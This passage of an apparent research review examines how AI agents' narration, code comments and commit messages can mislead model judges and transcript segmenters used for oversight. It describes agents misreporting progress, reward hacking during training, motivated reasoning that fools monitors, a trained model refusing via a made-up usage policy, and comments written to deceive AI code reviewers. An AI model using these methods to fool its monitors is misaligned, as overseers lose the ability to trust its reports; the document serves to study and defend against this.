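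In another run, an agent looking for cruises through the Suez Canal opened pages about French Polynesia, Croatia and the Great Lakes, and found nothing. In its original thoughts, the agent called these pages irrelevant. When the thoughts were rewritten to present the same clicks as a systematic search, the judge accepted the lack of results as a valid answer. A segmenter could easily label the first version "browse unrelated cruise pages" and the second "rule out other cruise routes". Both labels fit the clicks, but a reviewer would learn only from the first that the agent was lost.

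The researchers also ran a small study with live agents, giving 50 tasks to two versions of a browser agent based on GPT-5-mini. They told one version to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and treat problems as minor. The two succeeded about equally often, but both judge models overestimated the confident version's success rate, GLM-4.1V by 19.6 points and GPT-4o by 22.9 points.

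Part of that gap would probably exist with any narration style, since both judges pass about 30% of failed runs even with the original thoughts. The comparison between the confident and plain agents is better evidence of an effect, because the judges rated the confident one substantially higher. Instructions about style can also change what an agent does, so the main experiment rewrote finished runs.

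### Warnings, rubrics and more computation

The warning in the table's last column tells the judge to base its verdict on the actions and screenshots, because the agent's thoughts may be wrong or misleading. It is the simplest defence to copy into a segmenter's prompt. It removed more than half of the rise for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but only a third for GPT-4o and hardly any for Pixtral-12B, the two models that most needed it.

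The researchers also had the judge list the key points that a successful run must satisfy, then check the run against this rubric. This helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning did. Such a rubric depends on the user's task, and a segmenter has no similar list of what a segment in the middle of a run should contain.

More computation helped a little. Increasing the votes per run from 4 to 32 took eight times as much computation and reduced the rise in GPT-4o's false positives under invented progress from about 93% to 84%. These percentages appear to be relative to the judge's original error rate. If so, the rise fell from about 27 percentage points to between 24 and 25. Against confident style, the same increase in votes reduced GPT-4o's relative rise from 23% to 15%. Voting works best on errors that vary between attempts, and a false statement in the transcript is the same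 in every attempt.

Longer reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 more. When the agent invented progress, the model's relative rise fell from 36% to 22% as its thinking budget grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. When the agent wrote in a confident style, the benefit shrank at still larger budgets.

Most of these gains came with more missed successes. Strong warnings, or removing the thoughts, cut the flip rate by up to 30% to 40% in relative terms, but the judges then recognised 10 to 20 percentage points fewer of the runs that had succeeded. The researchers suspect that the defences mainly make a judge stricter without making it better at telling real progress from invented progress. A segmenter that became stricter in the same way would put alarming labels on routine steps, which would take up the reviewer's time.

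### Evidence from newer models

The nine judges date from 2024 and 2025, and no one appears to have repeated the full experiment with models from 2026. The closest replication is *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026), which used newer models to monitor coding agents. It found that changing the narration had little effect when the commands revealed a violation, but a large effect when they did not.

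Xu and Gao tested the effect of wording by having another model paraphrase the agent's reasoning at the faulty step while keeping its claims. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 in naming that step changed by less than 2 points. This fits the finding in *Gaming the Judge* that false content did more damage than style. But because the claims stayed the same, the test doesn't show how Claude Sonnet 5 would respond to invented progress.

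Narration can mislead even if nobody rewrites it. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes runs in which an agent explains a plan and ends with a polished confirmation although the booking failed. On customer-service tasks, the judge passed 17.3% of failed runs with a generic rubric and 11.5% with one derived from runs with known outcomes. The improvement amounts to three runs and was measured with a single small model, so it is weak evidence for the new rubric. The 17.3% is more useful here because nobody had deliberately rewritten the narration.

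None of these experiments measures how often agents make false claims in reports on real work, or whether training makes such claims more common.

### Why a success verdict is not a segment label

A claim of success affects a segmenter's description less than it affects a judge's verdict. In the Beppu run, "choose travel dates" would be a fair label for the date selection with either version of the thoughts, so the rewriting would not change it. But the label wouldn't have shown a reviewer that the date was wrong with either version. Segmenters may resist misleading narration partly because their labels are vague.

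The agent's narration should also have less effect on labels when its actions are easy to read. The web agents in *Gaming the Judge* mostly clicked on numbered page elements, which mean little without an explanation. In a coding run, the command that disables a test typically names the test and shows the change, so a segmenter can describe the command from its text, whatever the agent says about it. Shiromani and Richter's result for revealing commands is consistent with this.

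Labels are easier to move than verdicts for two other reasons. First, a judge can compare the agent's claims with the user's task and the final screen, but the user set no separate task for steps 7–8 of the date parser run, so the agent's note may be the only statement of their purpose. If the note misstates it, the segmenter has nothing equally explicit to weigh against the note. Second, a label can become less informative by degrees, for example from "disable failing test" to "adjust tests" to "finish repair". A verdict has only two values, so experiments on verdicts cannot detect this kind of drift.

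Wrong labels are also harder to identify. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares a model's judgments of agent runs with those of people. Agreement was consistently lower on the process (how the agent went about the task) than on the outcome, which the researchers attribute to process judgments being more subjective. Segment labels describe the process, so when misleading narration changes a label's wording, the change will sometimes be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement between readers.

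In Xu and Gao's task, the judge has to name the faulty step, which is somewhere between giving a verdict and assigning a label. Like a segmenter, the judge must locate something within the run, but it has been told that the run contains an error. A segmenter gets no such warning when it reads a run that appears successful.

So the flip rate for labels could be higher or lower than the 41.8% for GPT-4o. Narration probably changes labels least when the command alone makes clear what a step is for, and most when the step's purpose is unclear.

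### What the agent's words add about boundaries

Segmenters are worse at placing exact boundaries than at grouping related steps, even when nothing in the transcript is misleading. *AgentPProf* (2026) compares a segmentation by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with 2,948 stages that people marked in 405 coding runs. Codex scored 0.764 on an F1 measure of whether it grouped related steps together, but only 0.480 on exact boundaries. When boundaries are this hard to place, any hint in the text could influence where a segmenter puts them.

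Speakers often announce a change of topic. *Def-DTS* (2025), a method for segmenting dialogue, builds on earlier research that found that cue phrases correlate with topic boundaries. *Zero-Shot Cue-Grounded Topic Segmentation of Spoken Documents* (2026) has a language model look for explicit transitions, such as a speaker saying that staffing comes next, and rely on the content where it finds none. Agents write similar announcements before starting something new. No published work seems to measure how closely transcript segmenters follow them.

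The best evidence on what an agent's words add to its commands comes from Wei, whose agents declared each new hypothesis about the cause of a bug. In one run, on an HTML sanitizer that returned elements in reverse order, the agent went through four hypotheses, which lasted 18, 4, 4 and 23 messages. The second passed the agent's own check, but the agent abandoned it. Someone reading only the commands would have seen the check pass and had little reason to draw a boundary there.

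Wei annotated 13 runs without the declarations and matched 24 of 40 boundaries. Wei saw the commands, their outputs and a machine-written description of each command, and knew what kind of boundary to look for. Wei placed 62 marks, so more than half were wrong. Wei's Pk score was 0.452, compared with 0.488 for the same number of random marks (lower is better). An expert in the code might do better, and an annotator with no stake in the result might do worse.

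The mechanical rule placed a mark after each test. The strict version, which counted only standard test commands, placed 41 marks and matched 4 boundaries, compared with 5.6 expected by chance. The permissive version, which counted anything that looked like a check, placed 273 marks and matched 29 boundaries, compared with 29.4 expected by chance.

Wei had a model match blocks of actions to hypotheses. An earlier version of the test left in the agent's declarations, and the model scored 58% because it could find the hypothesis by matching the text. Without the declarations, it scored 48%, and chance was 22%. In a larger comparison, the score was 50% for blocks cut at the declared boundaries and 43% for blocks of equal length.

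The agent's words contain information about boundaries that its actions only partly reveal. A segmenter that ignores them will miss changes of direction, but following them lets the agent influence where the boundaries fall. Wei's agents had no reason to misplace a declaration, so the experiment doesn't measure how far a dishonest agent could exploit this. The experiment also treats changes in the agent's own hypotheses as the correct boundaries, while a reviewer may care more about when the agent did something that needs checking than about when it changed its mind. *DENSE* (2026), for example, prompts its model to prefer a boundary where the work shifts from exploration to irreversible changes, such as overwriting or deleting files.

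Even an honest declaration can lead a segmenter to put a boundary in the wrong place. When Wei moved every boundary by a fixed distance, the model matched blocks to hypotheses best when the boundaries fell two messages before the declarations. Wei did not test whether the difference could be due to chance, but it would make sense if agents change course first and write it down afterwards. In that case, a segmenter that cuts at the declaration would leave the first steps of the new activity in the old segment.

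Fine-tuning can make a model depend on even more superficial features of the narration. In the household-game runs, the agent's reasoning almost always stopped at the faulty step, a side effect of how the benchmark's developers had inserted the errors. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small Qwen models on these runs, and the models then identified the faulty step almost perfectly. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning to the later steps, the fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 points. Their new wrong answers were all steps after the error, mostly towards the end of the run. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such fine-tuning, lost 4 and 9 points. A segmenter fine-tuned on transcripts with a similar pattern could place its boundaries based on when the agent writes reasoning, which the agent controls.

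### Step 7 of the date parser run

In a paired test on the date parser run, the plain note at step 7 could describe the step as disabling a failing test, and the misleading note could describe it as finishing the parser repair.

The label depends on how much weight the segmenter gives the agent's note. The command at step 7 still shows the change to the test, and the output at step 8 may list a skipped test. If the agent wrote that the failing test now passes, a careful segmenter could find the contradiction in those two steps. If the agent wrote that the test was out of date, the segmenter would have to go back to the bug report and the code from steps 1–4, because steps 7–8 wouldn't show whether this was true. It could avoid the problem by labelling the action and leaving out the agent's reason.

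The earlier hypothetical example assumed a 0.9 chance of inspection with the accurate label and 0.2 with the misleading one. If the note flipped the label as often as invented progress flipped GPT-4o's verdicts (41.8% of the time), the chance of inspection would fall from 0.9 to 0.582 × 0.9 + 0.418 × 0.2 ≈ 0.61. For o4-mini, the rise in false positives implies a flip rate of about 8%, which would lower the chance to about 0.84. Real labels could be more or less reliable than these estimates suggest, but the choice of model clearly matters.

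The boundary after step 6 depends more on the developer's instructions. If a new segment requires a change in the agent's intention, as in *HISR*, the misleading note removes the most explicit sign of that change, because the stated intention is still to repair the parser. A rule that cuts after every test run would place boundaries after steps 6 and 8 regardless of the note. In Wei's runs, that kind of rule did no better than chance at recovering the agent's changes of hypothesis. Here it happens to put steps 7 and 8, which the reviewer needs to see, in their own segment.

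If the boundary does disappear, a segmenter may get the label wrong even if it ignores the note. It could still label steps 5–8 "edit and test parser", because that is most of what happens in them.

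## How training can teach an agent to please its segmenter

In the experiments described so far, someone wrote the misleading narration or told the agent how to write. Training can also produce such narration when no one, including the agent, plans to deceive a reviewer. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, a reward function scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely in future. The score usually covers a whole attempt, so the algorithm cannot reward the work separately from the narration.

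Suppose two attempts at the date parser task contain the same actions and results, and only the note at step 7 differs. A reward based on tests alone scores them equally. If the reward also depends on a language model's reading of the transcript, the attempt with the more flattering note may score higher, and training makes similar notes more likely. Over thousands of attempts, the agent could learn to describe its work favourably. This would be reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

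Developers have already built segmenters into training, which gives agents an opportunity to manipulate them. *HISR*, from March 2026, uses a segmenter's boundaries to compute rewards, and *Marathoner*, from September 2026, mainly uses a segmenter's descriptions. Neither paper reports that an agent manipulated its segmenter, and neither describes a test for such manipulation.

### Boundaries that affect the reward

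*HISR* trains a small Llama model on simulated household tasks and online shopping. Each run gets one score at the end. That score shows little about which steps helped, so the method divides the credit among subgoals.

GPT-4o does the segmenting. It reads the task and every turn's thought, action and observation, and returns a list of turn ranges with a sentence or two explaining each boundary. Only the ranges matter for the reward. A reward model built on the agent then learns to give each segment a contribution $r_i$, such that the contributions add up to the run's final score $R$. It does this by minimising

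$$\Big(R-\sum_i r_i\Big)^2$$

Another model estimates each turn's importance by comparing the probability of the agent's response given the rest of the run with its probability given only the earlier turns. A segment's importance $z_i$ is the sum of its turns' importance, and its reward is proportional to $r_i z_i$. The agent also gets a smaller reward for each action that the environment can execute.

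Because importance adds up within a segment, moving a boundary can change the reward even if nothing in the run changes. For example, if two single-turn segments each have a contribution of 0.2 and an importance of 1, multiplying contribution by importance gives 0.2 for each, or 0.4 in total. If the segmenter merges them and the reward model gives the merged segment their combined contribution of 0.4, its importance is 2 and the product is 0.8. The method rescales these values afterwards, but the merged segment still gains relative to the rest of the run.

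The agent's thoughts can influence every part of this calculation, including the segment boundaries GPT-4o sets. GPT-4o tended to group an agent's repeated failed attempts at the same subgoal into one segment. The reward model also takes the thoughts as input, and the importance estimate covers the agent's whole response, including its thought.

The pressure on the narration is probably weak, however. The reward model learned from about 90,000 runs that the researchers collected before reinforcement learning began, so the agent could not yet have adapted to it. The final scores in those runs came from the environments. On ALFWorld, one of the household benchmarks, the trained agent succeeded in 83.6% of tasks with segment-level rewards and 82.1% without them. The environment determines success there, so an agent that had only learned to write pleasing thoughts would not have improved. In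 the shopping tasks, GPT-4o classified 89.3% of runs as too simple to divide, and the researchers rewarded individual turns instead.

### A bonus based on phase summaries

*Marathoner* trains a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters to work for hours on programming tasks. A run gets a reward of 1 if it passes all of the task's unit tests and 0 otherwise. It can also get a bonus of 0.5 for valuable work in its second half.

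To decide on the bonus, another model, Qwen-3.8-Max, reads the whole transcript, divides it into phases, and describes what the agent did in each phase and what resulted. A separate call to the model then returns 1 for each phase that contains an exceptionally valuable operation, such as finding and fixing an important hidden bug. One such phase in the second half of the run is enough for the agent to get the bonus.

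The judging call receives only the phase's summary. Under its prompt, the stated result must support the operation's importance, and the model must return 0 when the evidence is ambiguous. But the stated result is part of the summary, so if the summary repeats a false claim by the agent, the judge has no transcript to check it against. The agent's notes could also influence where phases begin, and therefore whether a phase counts as late.

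The unit tests limit what flattering narration can achieve. A failing run with the bonus scores 0.5, which is still less than a passing run without it. But the training algorithm, GRPO, compares attempts at the same task with one another. It usually gives attempt $i$, with reward $R_i$, an advantage of

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that task. A positive advantage makes the text of an attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

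*Marathoner* uses eight attempts per task. If all eight fail the tests and two receive the bonus, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, which gives those two attempts an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six about −0.58. The advantages would be the same if two attempts had passed the tests and none had received a bonus, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference between the bonus of 0.5 and the passing reward of 1. So on tasks that the agent cannot yet solve, the entire learning signal comes from a model's reading of the transcript. Such tasks are probably common in this training, since 3,000 of the 8,000 tasks combine five others and earn a reward only if every test passes.

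The bonus seems to have encouraged some real work. Adding it to a basic version of the training raised the score on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software problems, from 22.7 to 24.6, and the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line skills, from 51.3 to 54.4. With the full method, a larger bonus of 0.8 lowered the FrontierSWE score from 26.4 to 24.1. The researchers suggest that with the larger bonus, the agent put too little emphasis on correctness in some attempts. FrontierSWE has only 17 problems, so differences this small in its scores could be due to chance.

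These scores do not rule out that the agent's narration also became more flattering, because an agent can get better at both doing its work and advertising it. One sign of more flattering narration would be a bonus that rises during training on tasks where the test results do not improve. The paper describes a steady increase in the overall reward but does not report the bonus separately.

### A simulator that praised its own output

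Reward hacking of this kind has occurred in a model that simulates an agent's tools. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict what a terminal, website or app would return in response to an agent's action. A judge model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality.

During training, the simulator learned to add assurances that an operation had succeeded and that all the details were correct. It also learned to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both changes raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more faithful to the real environment.

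The researchers give no figures for how often this happened or how much it raised the scores. Their account shows that a model can pick up the habit during a large training run, but not how strong the habit becomes. The setting also differs from an agent's because the simulator writes tool outputs and its judge gives a grade. Even so, the added sentences assured the reader that an operation had worked, as an overconfident progress note would.

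*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes three countermeasures. For some of the data, a program checks whether the prediction is right, and this result makes up a tenth of the combined reward. Where only one output is correct, the judge is told to require an exact match, so praise does not increase the reward. The system also removes the simulator's reasoning before the judge reads the prediction. The paper does not measure how much each one helped. *Marathoner* relies more on tests, which account for up to 1 point of the maximum reward of 1.5, but its summarizer still reads the agent's narration.

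### Misleading reasoning that no model had graded

An agent can also learn to produce misleading reasoning when the reward depends only on its answers. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to give a particular kind of answer, such as complying with harmful requests or recommending a safe option over a risky one. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, they put no direct pressure on its reasoning. They then tested the model with a "constitution", a list of principles in its prompt that called for the opposite behaviour.

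As training progressed, the model violated the constitution more often and increasingly argued in its reasoning that its answers were consistent with it. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a conclusion chosen in advance. The model need not intend to deceive. Its written reasoning could accurately record how it reached its answer and still mislead a reader, because the process was biased.

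Howe and Carroll then tested whether the reasoning misled a monitor, the original Llama 3 8B Instruct. The monitor judged each answer with and without the reasoning, and received the constitution both times. The researchers counted the cases in which the monitor correctly identified a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer after also reading the reasoning.

The number of such cases rose over training in all five settings, each with about 60 test questions. The paper plots counts for this monitor and gives no rate, which makes the rise harder to interpret. The model also committed more violations as training went on, so the number of misled verdicts could have risen even if the share of violations that misled the monitor had stayed the same. The count also leaves out cases in which the reasoning helped the monitor notice a violation.

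Howe and Carroll got much better results with a stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The other model's reasoning misled it in only 0 to 2 of about 60 cases, regardless of how long that model had been trained. In one case where Gemini was misled, the constitution required the trained model to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit. The model chose an immediate payoff instead, partly reasoning that it might not need the later one in a year, and Gemini accepted this.

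Size may not be the only reason for the difference, because Gemini also reasoned before answering and comes from a different developer than the model it was checking. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and newer small models may be harder to mislead than Llama 3 8B, from 2024. But small monitors are attractive because they cost less to run, and the same is true of small segmenters, which may have to read millions of tokens. Howe and Carroll warn that sending difficult cases to a larger model would not solve the problem, because a small monitor misled by the reasoning would be unlikely to pass the case on.

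The experiment used short answers to single questions, and the monitor had to decide whether each answer followed given principles. A segmenter usually has no such principles to apply. If an agent has learned to justify what it was going to do anyway, it might argue in its note at step 7 that disabling the test was consistent with the user's instructions, and the segmenter could repeat that argument in the label.

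### Segmenters used only for human review

Many segmenters, including Transect, help people read transcripts and play no part in computing rewards. Agents cannot adapt directly to these segmenters' labels, because training cannot favour narration for its effect on them. But grades from other models may have shaped how an agent writes, and that way of writing may influence a segmenter too.

The best evidence on such carry-over concerns chat answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to score well with a judge based on Qwen3-4B. The trained model learned to refuse requests by citing a usage policy it had made up, and then to assess its own refusal as appropriate. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b also gave these answers high scores, even though its prompt included safeguards against answers written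 to inflate the score.

GPT-4.1 also favored the trained model's answers. In the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers from different models, the trained model won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. This is stronger evidence than the gpt-oss-120b result that the effect carries over to other judges, because the Qwen judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's scores and reasoning, while GPT-4.1 had no role in the training. The test is not fully independent, since OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b.

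The same paper also contains evidence to the contrary. Liu and colleagues trained other models to please judges that gave a score without reasoning first. As training continued, these judges' scores kept rising, while scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. The models had learned something specific to the judge used in their training. So a habit may carry over from one reader to another only if it exploits a weakness they share.

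In *Gaming the Judge*, invented progress misled judges from several developers, so false claims of success may exploit a weakness that different models share. It is unknown whether they would mislead a segmenter to the same degree. No published experiment appears to have trained an agent against one model reader and then measured the effect on a segmenter's labels.

Howe and Carroll's result is a more general problem for the objection, because their model learned to write misleading reasoning even though no reader graded that reasoning. Removing the segmenter from the reward would not prevent this. Developers can also put the labels back into training by accident. If they discard runs with alarming labels before training the next model, or adjust the reward until such labels become rare, they select for runs with reassuring labels. These will include some runs in which the agent behaved no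 better and only described its actions more favourably.

Carry-over to a segmenter would be fairly easy to test. The *Marathoner* researchers trained versions of their agent with and without the bonus. Someone could run both on the same tasks and give the transcripts to a segmenter from another developer. Human readers would have to label the same steps, because the two versions would also act differently, and that alone could change the segmenter's labels. If the segmenter's labels were more favourable than the human ones, and by a wider margin for the version trained with the bonus, the habit would have carried over.

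## Comments, names and commit messages that describe the work falsely

Besides its narration, an agent describes its work in code comments, function and file names, and commit messages (the notes saved with each change). If it opens a pull request, which asks a project's maintainers to accept a set of changes, it also writes a title and a description. All this text is part of the agent's tool calls, so a segmenter still reads it if the developer removes the narration.

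In the date parser run, the call at step 7 contains the edit that disables the test and any comment the agent adds next to it. The commit message follows in steps 9–12. If that message mentions only a repaired parser, it misleads the segmenter in much the same way as a note at step 7 would, but it is part of the record of the agent's actions.

These descriptions also outlast the run. Another agent may read the comment or message a month later, and its transcript will then contain a false description that the agent did not write. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because comments often become false when someone changes the code and forgets to update them.

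### How often agents misdescribe their changes

The best figures come from pull requests. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to popular public projects. They gave each description a score between 0 and 1 for how well it matched the code:

$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

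Here $s_s$ measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed, $s_f$ whether the agent changed the kinds of file it mentions, and $s_t$ whether the wording suits the type of task. The researchers counted a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch and found 406 such mismatches (1.7%).

The true rate is probably higher. When the researchers checked 600 pull requests by hand, the score had flagged only 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms. They also counted partly accurate descriptions as accurate. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

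Two of the researchers sorted 432 partly or wholly inaccurate pull request descriptions by what was wrong with them. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent had not made, another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only generic or placeholder text. These percentages are shares of the inaccurate descriptions, not of all agents' pull requests.

Many of the claims about changes that weren't made may come from unfinished work. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains any changes at all, and to look for signs that the work is still in progress or has failed. An agent that describes its plan and then saves nothing has written a false description, but it has hardly hidden anything. Understated scope is more relevant to oversight because the agent made a change that the description leaves out. In the date parser run, a commit message that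 mentioned the parser but not the disabled test would understate the scope.

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80.0% of the others. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 mismatches, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. For Cursor, another coding agent, they accepted 67.7% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 73.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. People may therefore be rejecting empty or failed pull requests without being especially good at spotting subtler false descriptions.

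The score is also poor at detecting a false reason for a change. For example, an agent might write that it fixed the date parser and updated an outdated test. If it did change the parser and a test file, the description would probably score well even if the test was not outdated, because the wording fits a bug fix. The 1.7% is therefore weak evidence of how often agents misstate the purpose of their work.

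### How names and messages affect descriptions of code

A segmenter has to describe what code is for, and models rely heavily on names to do this. *When Names Disappear* (2025) tested how well models summarised code stripped of its meaningful names. Scores for summaries of single methods fell by about 9 to 12 points on average, and scores for whole classes, which group many methods, fell further. Scores fell less for programs from coding competitions, which tend to use names like "a" and "n" anyway. GPT-4o did very well on the original code but declined the most without the names.

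*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that misleading names can pull a model's output towards what they suggest, as well as removing information. When the researchers replaced one name at a time, replacing the function's name damaged summaries more than replacing a parameter's or variable's name, even though the function's name appeared only 1.11 times on average in each piece of code.

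A model can also keep a false but plausible name even when it works closely with the code. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed readable programs from deliberately scrambled ones and kept wrong but plausible names. This case study covers only one model, but the task required much more attention to the code than a segmenter would normally give.

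*CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice false commit messages. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the messages for real changes to open-source projects so that they no longer matched the code. After filtering, the dataset had 19,967 false messages and 32,160 accurate ones. Six open models judged whether each message was consistent with its change.

The following table shows the results for five of the seven types of false message. The averages give each model equal weight.

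| What is false about the message | Average share detected | Share detected by Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| It names a file that the author did not change | 73% | 91% |
| It claims an extra change | 66% | 94% |
| It gives the wrong operation, such as "remove" for "add" | 66% | 82% |
| It leaves out a significant change | 64% | 85% |
| It gives the wrong purpose | 47% | 67% |

Models can check a file path by comparing two pieces of text, but to check a stated purpose they have to understand what the change does and why someone would want it. Zhang and colleagues note that the code change alone may not contain enough information to do this. In one example, a developer removed a debugging hook because it could cause a bug. The false message described the removal correctly but said its purpose was to improve monitoring. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b accepted the message under all four prompting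 methods and repeated the false purpose in three of its four explanations.

The paper's headline average detection rate for false messages is 85.95%, but its results by type imply 63.8%. The paper appears to have swapped the detection rate with the share of accurate messages that the models correctly accepted. On average, the models accepted more than a third of the false messages, even though their only task was to look for inconsistencies. They are all open models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well do better.

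### Conflicting results on misleading comments

Studies disagree about how much misleading text affects code reviewers. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found almost no effect. He wrote 100 short programs, each with one known vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit), and prepared several versions of each that differed only in their comments. Eight models reviewed them in a total of 9,366 evaluations. The main comparison is between programs without comments and the same programs with comments that falsely describe them as safe.

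Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the vulnerabilities when the code had no comments and 94% when it had the misleading ones. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 93.0% and 91.9%. The largest drop was 4.1 percentage points, for Perplexity Sonar Pro, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2 found 5 points more with the misleading comments. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. More elaborate misleading comments, which Thornton tried on 30 of the programs, were no more effective.

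The results for Llama 3.3 show why a flip rate should be compared with a background rate, which is how often answers change between identical runs. Without comments, the model found 72 of the vulnerabilities. With the misleading comments, it missed 12 of those 72, a flip rate of 17%, but it also found 11 that it had previously missed. Most of these changes were probably ordinary variation between runs. Thornton ran each combination only once, so we can't measure that variation directly.

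With 100 programs, the experiment would very likely have detected a drop of 10 points, but it could easily have missed a drop of 3 or 4. The scoring may also hide part of the effect. It counted a vulnerability as found if the model's response contained a relevant keyword, and some misleading comments contained such keywords. A model that merely repeated the comment could get credit for a detection. Thornton checked 14 responses to the more elaborate comments and found one case of this.

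Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports larger effects. In March 2026, the company's threat intelligence team, Cloudforce One, found scripts on its platform containing thousands of lines of text addressed to AI reviewers, mostly claims that the code was safe. The team then added similar comments to 100 scripts already known to be malicious or abusive and had seven models classify them in 18,400 calls.

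On average, the models detected 67.3% of the scripts without added comments. Detection fell to 53.3% when the comments made up less than 1% of a file, but rose to 99% when they made up more than 25%, because the models treated so many assurances as a sign of fraud.

File size may explain part of this pattern. A handful of comments makes up less than 1% of a file only if the file is fairly large, and the models detected nearly all scripts under 500 KB but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 MB, regardless of the comments. The 67.3% baseline appears to include scripts of every size, so the group with sparse comments may contain more large files. File size is less likely to explain why one cheaper model's detection rate across the collection fell from 90% to 67% with as few as 20 comments per script. Cloudflare doesn't name the models, so these results are hard to follow up.

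When a script contained 1,000 or more of these comments, some of the most capable models also sometimes stopped answering in the required format. If the same happened to a segmenter, part of a run might have no labels.

The largest effects come from text around the code. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, kept the code fixed and changed what the prompt told the model about its author, the aim of the review or the result of an earlier check. Each kind of context had a reassuring version and an alarming one. The researchers measured a model's susceptibility as

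$$\frac{|R_{\text{alarming}}-R_{\text{reassuring}}|}{R_{\text{neutral}}}$$

where $R$ is recall, the share of vulnerable code that the model flags. Average susceptibility across eight models was 33.2% for the framing of the review, 23.5% for the earlier result and 18.4% for the author.

These figures overstate what reassuring text alone would do, because they also include the effect of alarming text. For example, attributing the code to a senior security engineer lowered Mistral Small 3's recall by 17.5 points, while attributing it to a junior developer raised recall by 6.0. The gap is 23.5 points, but only the 17.5-point drop is relevant to an agent trying to make its work look routine.

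A second experiment is closer to what happens when an agent writes its own pull requests. Shahriar and colleagues put all three kinds of reassurance into the text of a simulated pull request and its commit message, then measured the flip rate, which is the share of correct detections that disappeared. It ranged from 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97% for Llama 3.3, with GPT-5.2 at 33% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 45%.

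The models were not very good at this task to begin with. Half of the 870 C and C++ functions were vulnerable and the other half were harmless counterparts, but only 49% to 55% of the functions the models flagged were vulnerable. The context changed how many functions of both kinds the models flagged but didn't help them tell the two apart. Many of the detections that disappeared may therefore have been lucky guesses.

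### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the tests in which the misleading text came with the code.

| | Thornton | Cloudflare | Shahriar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading text | Comments in the code | Comments in the code, many addressed to AI reviewers | Pull request and commit text |
| Code under review | 100 programs written for the test, usually 15–60 lines | 100 real scripts, some over 3 MB | 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions from a public dataset |
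| Models | Eight | Seven, unnamed | Eight |
| Result | No significant effect | Average detection of 67.3% without comments, 53.3% with sparse ones and 99% with very many | 16% to 97% of correct detections lost |

The choice of model matters, but it can't explain all of the difference between the two studies, because both tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Thornton's experiment, misleading comments reduced the two models' detections by about 3% and 4%, respectively, while in the simulated pull requests their detections fell by 33% and 45%.

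The difficulty of the code is a better explanation. Thornton's programs were short, and the commercial models found about nine in ten of the vulnerabilities without help. When the evidence is that clear, a comment is unlikely to change the verdict. The models were much less certain about the functions in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. Even there, the context had less effect on the detection of flaws with a recognisable pattern than of those that required reasoning about the program's state. Information about the author changed recall by 8.6 points for the first kind and 17.0 for the second.

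Program size probably has a similar effect. In a 40-line program, the flaw is close enough to any comment about it for the model to compare the two, but the model may never find the relevant lines in a script of several megabytes. Cloudflare's results suggest that length alone hides malicious code more effectively than misleading comments do.

The position and content of the text may also matter. A comment describes particular lines, while a pull request description covers the whole change, and the model reads it first. The simulated pull requests combined several kinds of reassurance, so the experiment doesn't show how much the position of the text contributed.

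In all three studies, the researchers wrote the misleading text without adapting it to the model's responses. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested an attacker that does adapt. The attacker's comments evaded each of four vulnerability detectors more than 90% of the time, although filtering comments before detection made the detectors much more resistant. Thornton's result is therefore reassuring about stale or careless comments and one-off attempts, but much less so about an attacker who can try repeatedly.

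An agent gets the feedback it needs to adapt in this way if it sees the segmenter's labels or if its training rewards favourable ones. Otherwise, its situation is closer to the one in Thornton's experiment.

### What this implies for segment labels

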